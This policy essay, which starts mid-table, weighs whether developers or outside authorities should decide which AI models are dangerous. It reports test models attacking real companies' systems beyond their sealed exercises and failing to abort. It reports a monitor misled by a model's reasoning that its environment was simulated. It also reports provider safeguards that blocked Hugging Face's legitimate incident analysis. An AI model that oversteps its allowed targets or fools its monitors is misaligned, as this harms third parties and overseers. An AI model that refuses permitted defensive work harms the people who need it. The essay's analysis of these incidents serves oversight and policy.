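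| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". This appearance explains the mistake better than how the models were classified, since Anthropic already considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to restrict to trusted organisations. For the tests, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards so that testers could see their full ability. They were told to attack something and worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time. That is reasonable in a sealed environment, but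 Anthropic relied mainly on the environment's configuration to seal it, and the configuration was wrong.

Anthropic seems to have had no published rule for sorting tests into danger categories, so this wasn't under-classification in the strict sense. But the practices it adopted in August imply that the tests belonged in a much higher category. Anthropic now asks testers to check that the network is closed before every evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run live so they can end it.

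The damage was limited. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and never pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic hadn't noticed them either until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to look. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

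Anthropic also judged the incidents too leniently at first. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, after its researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic would still have been using a model that was more reckless than the company realized.

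Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The company doesn't use these filters in hacking tests because they flag so much of the activity. A filter that is too sensitive for a job can therefore leave it with less protection than a more precise filter would.

### What defenders and researchers lose

Hugging Face had the opposite problem when it investigated the July break-in. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and asked leading commercial models to analyse it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It lost little because a substitute was available, and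 running the model on its own computers kept the exposed credentials within the company. It said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to Soni and Singh of Reuters. They quote Shrenik Kothari, an analyst who wants companies to control who gets which abilities rather than simply remove the filters. This approach should work well for a known company that applies in advance, but a small hospital in the middle of an attack may not have time.

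The June order also closed the trusted route, because it covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Their concern is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented an attack that succeeded because defenders lacked the models during those 18 days.

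There is even less evidence about safety research. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models while it wrote the new practices. The pause was sensible, but it kept outside testers from examining those models' hacking abilities. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to a model's weights, so a ban on open release would hinder it. Nobody has measured how much safety research such restrictions have prevented. The tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended are a clearer example of lost work.

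### Doubted warnings and unreported accidents

False alarms may teach people to ignore true ones. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent study of the Fable 5 shutdown, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked Anthropic as a victim of its own fearmongering. In July, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. One of the firm's analysts paraphrased the disclosure as a boast that Anthropic had outdone OpenAI.

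The break-ins were real, so some people do discount true warnings. But earlier false alarms may not be the reason, since people may also distrust a company that has a product to sell. Better evidence that false alarms have this effect would be that organisations repaired their systems more slowly after an earlier warning had turned out to be false.

Over-classification also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test records. An authority that restricted models whenever their developer reported a break-in would have restricted Anthropic's, but not those of a rival that never searched. So far one disclosure has led to another, since OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic's search, but firms that have decided to stay quiet leave no evidence of it.

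Whether developers would test less depends on who has the burden of proof. If a model stays unrestricted until a test shows it is dangerous, developers have a reason to avoid testing, because a test can only lead to restrictions. If a model is restricted until its developer rules out the danger, the developer has to test it to get the restriction lifted. Under that rule, an overcautious authority is more likely to cause selective testing than too little testing, because developers will look for tests that clear their models.

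### Do restrictions push users towards open models?

Users may respond to a restriction by switching to models it doesn't cover. *Quantitative Analysis* provides a rough check using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. It compares each company's share of traffic before and during the June shutdown, and concludes that GLM, Zhipu's family of models, took most of the share Anthropic lost. Grouping the paper's figures differently weakens that conclusion.

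| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15, Fable 5 released and shut down | June 23–29, still shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

After the shutdown began, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, while the other four Chinese companies lost 8.5, more than GLM gained. Much of GLM's growth could therefore have come from other Chinese models. Zhipu also launched GLM-5.2 four days after the order, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have won users even without the shutdown. Anthropic's total traffic in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than before it released Fable 5.

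Lower prices were already drawing American companies to Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reports that these models had received more than 30 percent of US companies' OpenRouter traffic every week since February 8, four months before the order, peaking at 46 percent. They cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American models, and Fortune (2026) also attributes the shift to price and performance. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most companies do. A later Fortune article (2026) reports that spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, show only a minor shift and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate business purchases.

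Restrictions therefore don't seem to be the main reason users move, although Hugging Face did switch because of a filter. Switching increases AI risk only if the new model lets people do harm they couldn't have done with the old one. Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how close we are to that.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got better at hacking as Moonshot trained it more, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security-related data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version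 solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 percent on the same test and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 percent.

So a developer outside the American regime judged its own model too good at hacking to release unchanged. But it reduced that skill only modestly, and the new model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The test may also be fairly easy. K3 took control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 that the two government institutes set, so a score of 81 percent doesn't mean K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models.

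Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This threshold rises whenever closed models improve, so an open model could become much more dangerous and still stay below it. If Moonshot measures the frontier by what rivals have released, an American decision to withhold a model could also delay the Chinese open model that would otherwise follow.

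Chinese models may also come under regulation. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security argued that export controls don't slow attackers who have open and foreign models. She was probably right about the flaws described in the Amazon report, since weaker models could find them too. But K3 lagged behind the strongest closed models in July, which suggests that restricting those models could still deny attackers some capabilities, at least for a few months.

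### Do catastrophic stakes justify extra designations?

A common argument for caution is that an authority should accept many false alarms if doing so might prevent a catastrophe. This argument depends on the assumptions that a catastrophe would do far more harm than delay, that designating more projects as dangerous reduces that harm, and that reviewers can keep up with the extra designations.

A catastrophe would cost more than an ordinary delay. In the earlier invented example, a wrong designation cost $50 million and a wrong clearance $5 billion, so designating the model was worthwhile if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 1 percent. But suppose the model would help power companies repair their systems, and delaying it adds a 0.5 percent chance of a $100 billion attack. That raises the expected cost of a wrong designation to $550 million and the cut-off to about 10 percent.

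Large stakes also can't settle the question without an estimate of how likely the harm is. If the feared harm were $500 trillion, the original cut-off would fall to one in ten million, and nobody could prove that a spreadsheet program's chance of causing that harm was below it.

Extra designations reduce harm only if the resulting safeguards work. If the safeguards prevent a tenth of the harm, the cut-off in the original example rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and if they prevent a hundredth, it rises to 50 percent. A designation may prevent this little harm when people can already download a similar model, or when the danger comes from an activity that the label doesn't cover, as in Anthropic's tests. It could also increase the harm by sending users to a model with weaker safeguards.

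Reviewers can also become overloaded, as happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated monitors flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Flawed environments therefore stayed in use too long.

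AI can do some of this reviewing. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A person reading one per minute would have needed about 77 working years, so the company used Claude. But an AI reviewer can be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the package attack, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the monitor couldn't see that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

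Suppose an authority can properly study 65 projects a year. In the earlier example, a test flagged 65 of 1,000 projects, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones, so reviewers could study all 16. If the authority instead designated all 1,000 projects and studied 65 at random, it would typically reach only one or two of the dangerous ones. Designating everything could still help if the label triggered a precaution that needs little judgement, such as checking that a test network is closed. The argument from catastrophic stakes is therefore much stronger for simple, automatic precautions than for long reviews or bans.

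### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and a month-long test will show whether it is. Waiting for the result costs $20 million. If the model is dangerous and the developer has published its weights, the harm is $5 billion. If the developer has only offered the model through its own service, it can withdraw the model after the test, which limits the harm to $100 million.

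Publishing the weights now has an expected cost of $50 million, compared with $1 million for offering the hosted service now, so the developer should wait to publish the weights but go ahead with the service. The model and the chance of danger are the same in both cases, but the delay is worth paying for only before publishing the weights, because the developer can't reverse that step.

The case for waiting is weaker if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. If that would happen in six months, and a fifth of the model's harm would occur before then, publishing now adds an expected $10 million of harm, which is less than the cost of waiting. But if every developer of open models expects the others to publish soon, they may all release models that none of them would have released otherwise.

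A hosted release isn't fully reversible either, because withdrawing a model doesn't return stolen data or erase outputs that a rival has copied. A needless restriction also can't be fully reversed. Moussouris warned that export controls can do defenders harm that "takes years to undo". A temporary restriction can also last much longer than planned, as NIH's suspensions of research grants have.

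## Arguments for each side and ways to divide the decision

Either kind of mistake can be hard to undo, so it matters who makes the decision. The case for developers and the case for outside authorities each rest on several premises that need to be checked separately. A premise may support giving developers one of the five tasks, such as measuring a model, without supporting their control of the other four.

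### The case for developers

Developers know their models best because they choose the training data, watch a model improve, and can test it months before anyone else. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes President Trump telling reporters after meeting AI executives in September 2026, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

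But a danger rating also depends on what other people will do with the model, and developers may know little about that. Boeing had this problem with the 737 MAX airliner, whose flight-control software, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing had to rate how bad it would be if the software did this at the wrong moment, and American aviation rules set a maximum failure rate for each rating.

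| Rating | Rough meaning | The failure must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing rated a false activation of the software in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this rating assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, which would also have set off several other alarms. The company let the software rely on one sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor activated the software before two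 crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing had evidence against its own rating and didn't share it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a 2012 simulator session, and had found the result catastrophic.

The case is an imperfect test of expert knowledge, because Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The outside authority, the FAA, also did poorly. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Most airliners certified in much the same way have been very safe, so one disaster isn't enough to estimate an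 error rate. Still, Boeing knew the software better than anyone and got the rating wrong because it misjudged pilots. AI developers have to make similar guesses about students and hackers.

Developers can also act fastest. OpenAI paused work on Astra within days of its first tests, whereas FLIR waited 241 days for an export ruling on its thermal component. But a developer can act only on what it notices, and Anthropic took from January to August to find its earliest break-in. Officials can also act quickly, as when Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes, but they take longer to reach a well-founded decision. Developers' speed seems a good reason to let them impose a restriction immediately, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone when to lift it.

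A third premise, that lawsuits and bad publicity already make developers careful, is weaker when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $200 billion is considering a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million, a tenth of the total. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their losses.

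Companies worry about lawsuits. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But unpredictable claims don't help a company much in deciding how to classify its next model. Lawmakers could make liability clearer, and they could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to assess the model's danger too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give the other obligations in a proposed federal framework real consequences. It adds that the proposal states this only as a principle, and that turning it into a workable standard is the hardest part.

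Reputation encourages developers to be careful only if customers and investors can tell which ones are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the published policies a median score of 18 percent. A company that matched the best provider on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap was widest in risk governance, which includes who oversees the decisions. If reputation were a strong incentive, more companies would presumably have copied practices that a rival had already shown to be possible. However, the scores depend on the researchers' own criteria, and a company could run good tests but describe them badly.

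Officials may also lack the skill to judge a model. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal check before release would bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up. However, governments can hire experts, and the British and American institutes have found problems that developers then fixed. The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

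### The case for outside authorities

Developers don't bear most of the harm that a dangerous model could do, which is why the developer in the hypothetical example cleared a project that society should have designated as dangerous. Critics of regulation can accept this and point out that officials don't bear all the harm caused by delay either. That is true, but developers will complain about needless designations, so an agency is likely to hear when it has been too cautious, and may even give in too easily.

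Competition can also put candid developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that labels its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards that a rival with a similar model may skip. Anthropic gave a version of this reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them.

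Some developers have been candid anyway. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, though no law required it to. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. These steps are a sacrifice for a company in a race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A national rule could hold back all American developers together, though it wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

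A third argument is that the public needs one scale of danger. OpenAI has a cyber threshold and Anthropic doesn't, so two models equally capable of hacking could get different labels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that names no issuing office, says there is "no common measuring stick" and compares AI unfavourably with nuclear facilities, where each hazard category has its own required safeguards.

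A shared scale doesn't have to come from the government, though, and Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A mistake in a single official scale could cause every company's models to be misclassified in the same way, much as the government's secrecy guides spread mistakes. The scale American officials have developed so far is also secret. The anonymous proposal would partly answer these objections by having agencies test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

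If the public bears the risk, it should arguably have a say through its government, since people can vote for legislators but not on the thresholds that a developer such as Anthropic sets. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for a law that would require independent audits and have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards.

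Commerce's June order, which had neither a published threshold nor outside review, is good evidence that public authority is not automatically accountable. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports a statute with stated criteria and court review much more than it supports leaving the decision to whichever official has a power they can use.

### Sceptics of regulation

Some opponents expect the largest developers to control whatever regulator Congress creates. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The idea is that an established company can gain from expensive rules because its smaller competitors can't afford them. If every developer had to buy a $5 million audit, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it, and a start-up with $40 million would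 spend 12.5 percent.

Legislators can reduce that burden by exempting small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a House bill that sets duties according to the developer's size. But a size limit doesn't stop large companies from influencing the rules that apply to them. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the rival House bill and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

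If Hashim is right, Sacks had reason to suspect that Anthropic would seek rules that suited it, but was wrong to expect those rules to be harsh. A more charitable reading is that a law with clear limits could make it harder to block a model and still be fairer, because officials' current powers are broad and vague enough to have produced the June shutdown. Whether such a law would be better depends on how often officials would use the broader power well.

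Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) responds in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* to six principles for AI governance that Senator Maria Cantwell had outlined. He thinks a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This is partly an argument for a common scale, which advocates of strong regulation also want, but the two sides disagree about what should happen if the federal scale is too lenient. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, so that a state could still act on a danger Congress had missed. Londono's approach would prevent two states from giving the same model different labels, but a mistake in the federal rule would apply everywhere.

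### Who hires the auditor

Many proposals would have private auditors do the measuring. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the results depend on who hires the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

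The researchers and the state regulator kept that system for about half the plants. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Even if every plant the auditors reported really did break the limit, they missed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as the result of poor equipment.

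Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules during the trial and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants.

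The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have done little without repeat measurements if auditors had copied last year's numbers instead of taking new readings at the chimney.

AI auditing also differs in ways that could weaken the result. An engineer can check an auditor's chimney reading by repeating it with a standard instrument, but a second test of an AI model may be no better than the first. Gujarat also had many auditing firms, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. If three of them shared all the work, each could expect to audit the same developer again soon and might hope for other contracts from it, so assigning them at random would do less to protect their independence. The Gujarat study is still unusually strong evidence for the field, because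 it compares two arrangements for the same kind of audit at the same time. Most of the evidence on AI developers comes from reviews that a developer agreed to.

### Six ways to divide the tasks

The decision can be shared between developers and authorities in at least six ways. They differ in which tasks leave the developer.

| Design | What leaves the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer proposes, authority confirms | The final say in applying the threshold | The authority relies on the developer's file |
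| Dangerous until shown otherwise | The benefit of the doubt | Developers look for tests that clear their models |
| Random re-testing | Part of the measuring | The second test may share the first one's flaws |
| Assigned auditors | Most of the measuring | Few auditors are qualified |
| Call-in power | Applying the threshold, in cases the authority notices | Nobody catches a project that the authority overlooks |
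| Appeal with deadlines | The last word on disputed labels | Wrongly cleared models get no appeal unless outsiders can bring one |

These designs would have led to different results for Heron, the invented model that scored too low because of a weak test. An authority asked to confirm the developer's proposal would have read the low score and agreed, and so would an appeals court. A call-in power would have helped only if somebody had tipped off the authority. Random re-testing and assigned auditors could have produced the higher score if the new testers gave Heron more time and better tools.

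The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends licensing the most advanced systems and making developers prove that each one is suitable for release. Under this rule, a model is restricted if its safety is in doubt. Suppose the evidence clearly shows that 90 of 100 models are safe and leaves ten in doubt, two of which are dangerous. Using the invented costs from earlier, restricting all ten would waste $400 million on the eight safe models but avoid $10 billion of expected harm from the two dangerous ones. This benefit shrinks if developers can easily turn doubtful results into reassuring ones, and it disappears if they also judge whether their own proof is good enough. Anthropic's 2024 rule put the burden of proof on the company but let the company decide whether it had met that burden.

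In most industries, inspectors check a random sample of products because they can't check them all. There are so few frontier models that an authority could re-test every one, but repeating every test would take too long, so it could repeat a random sample of each model's tests. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests on a model and runs ten of them badly. An authority that repeats 20 has about a two in three chance of including at least one bad test. It must choose the 20 after the developer has submitted its results, or the developer could run only those tests carefully.

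Appeals need a deadline because the party that benefits from delay has no reason to hurry. The secrecy appeals panel has no effective deadline and would need 86 years to clear its queue. But a deadline has little force unless the law specifies what happens when the agency misses it. Letting the label lapse means that an understaffed agency clears dangerous models by default, while keeping it lets the agency win by waiting. The law could set different defaults for different decisions. The restriction on a hosted service could lapse, since its developer can still withdraw the model later, while the restriction on publishing weights could remain.

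An authority could make the decision using measurements from assigned auditors, and an independent panel could hear appeals. The auditors and the panel would each add expense and delay. Quick decisions on appeals may not be accurate, since Carpenter blames deadlines for some of the flaws in US drug review.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so all three fail Londono's test. The table lists them alongside the anonymous framework and two voluntary agreements.

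| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a licensing regime | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
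| Safety and Security Framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | No blocking power specified |
| Joint Commitment | Each company | Auditors the companies hire | The company |
| Paris Call | No common risk limits | Outsiders, "where appropriate" | No blocking power specified |

The FRONTIER Act changed considerably in a few months. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, announced the first version on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops that protection for developers, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.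 Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. If officials can block a dangerous model but have no binding safety standard to judge it against, they may have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, as Commerce did in June.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The bill would therefore have the government apply the threshold in every case, not only in those that officials happen to notice. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. This arrangement would resemble Gujarat's old system if developers choose and pay the organisations, and the new system if the regulator assigns them and repeats some of their tests.

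The SAFE AI Act would shift the most decision-making from developers to government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presented an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a licence that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

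The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In the summer, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* had objected that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards seem to be the clearest answer to that objection so far.

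The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, so officials would have the power to stop a model before they had the evaluators to judge it, which is roughly the position they were in last June.

The anonymous *Safety and Security Framework* would also place examiners inside companies, with full access to models and facilities, an idea taken from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Standards agencies, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would then check whether a model's safeguards matched its risk. But the text doesn't specify who would assign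 a model to a level, so developers might still make that decision, and examiners might check only whether the safeguards fit the assigned level. Embedded examiners could also grow too close to the people they supervise, as biosafety committees sometimes seem to do.

OpenAI prefers to build on the state laws. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, the company proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write into federal law the elements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, including evaluations of severe risks. Those laws let developers choose most of their own thresholds and tests. A federal version would give companies one set of rules but might still leave developers largely in charge of deciding which of their projects count as dangerous.

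None of the three proposals is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a formal Republican backer. In late September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive".

### The voluntary commitments

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a four-point agreement at the White House, officially titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses Trump's name for it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it included no means of enforcement.

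According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in early December that each must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

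The companies will hire their own auditors, as polluters did under Gujarat's old system. An AI company may well want an honest audit more than a polluter does, since its own model's mistakes can harm it, and a well-known auditor has a reputation to protect. But in principle, the Gujarat auditors had those incentives too. A company can also hire an auditor a month before its own standards are due, when there may be little to audit. The company will also write those standards, so an auditor could confirm that it had followed them without asking whether they put a model in the right category.

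In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered. The best argument for this approach is that the companies can start within weeks, whereas the SAFE AI Act's evaluators might not arrive until 2028. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start. If the first audits are published and contain real criticism, Congress could also learn from them which tests are worth requiring.

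The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader and looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer that signed it could still decide for itself when outside testing was appropriate. Shared alerts may be more useful, since Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Google and Meta, whose models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, did not sign.
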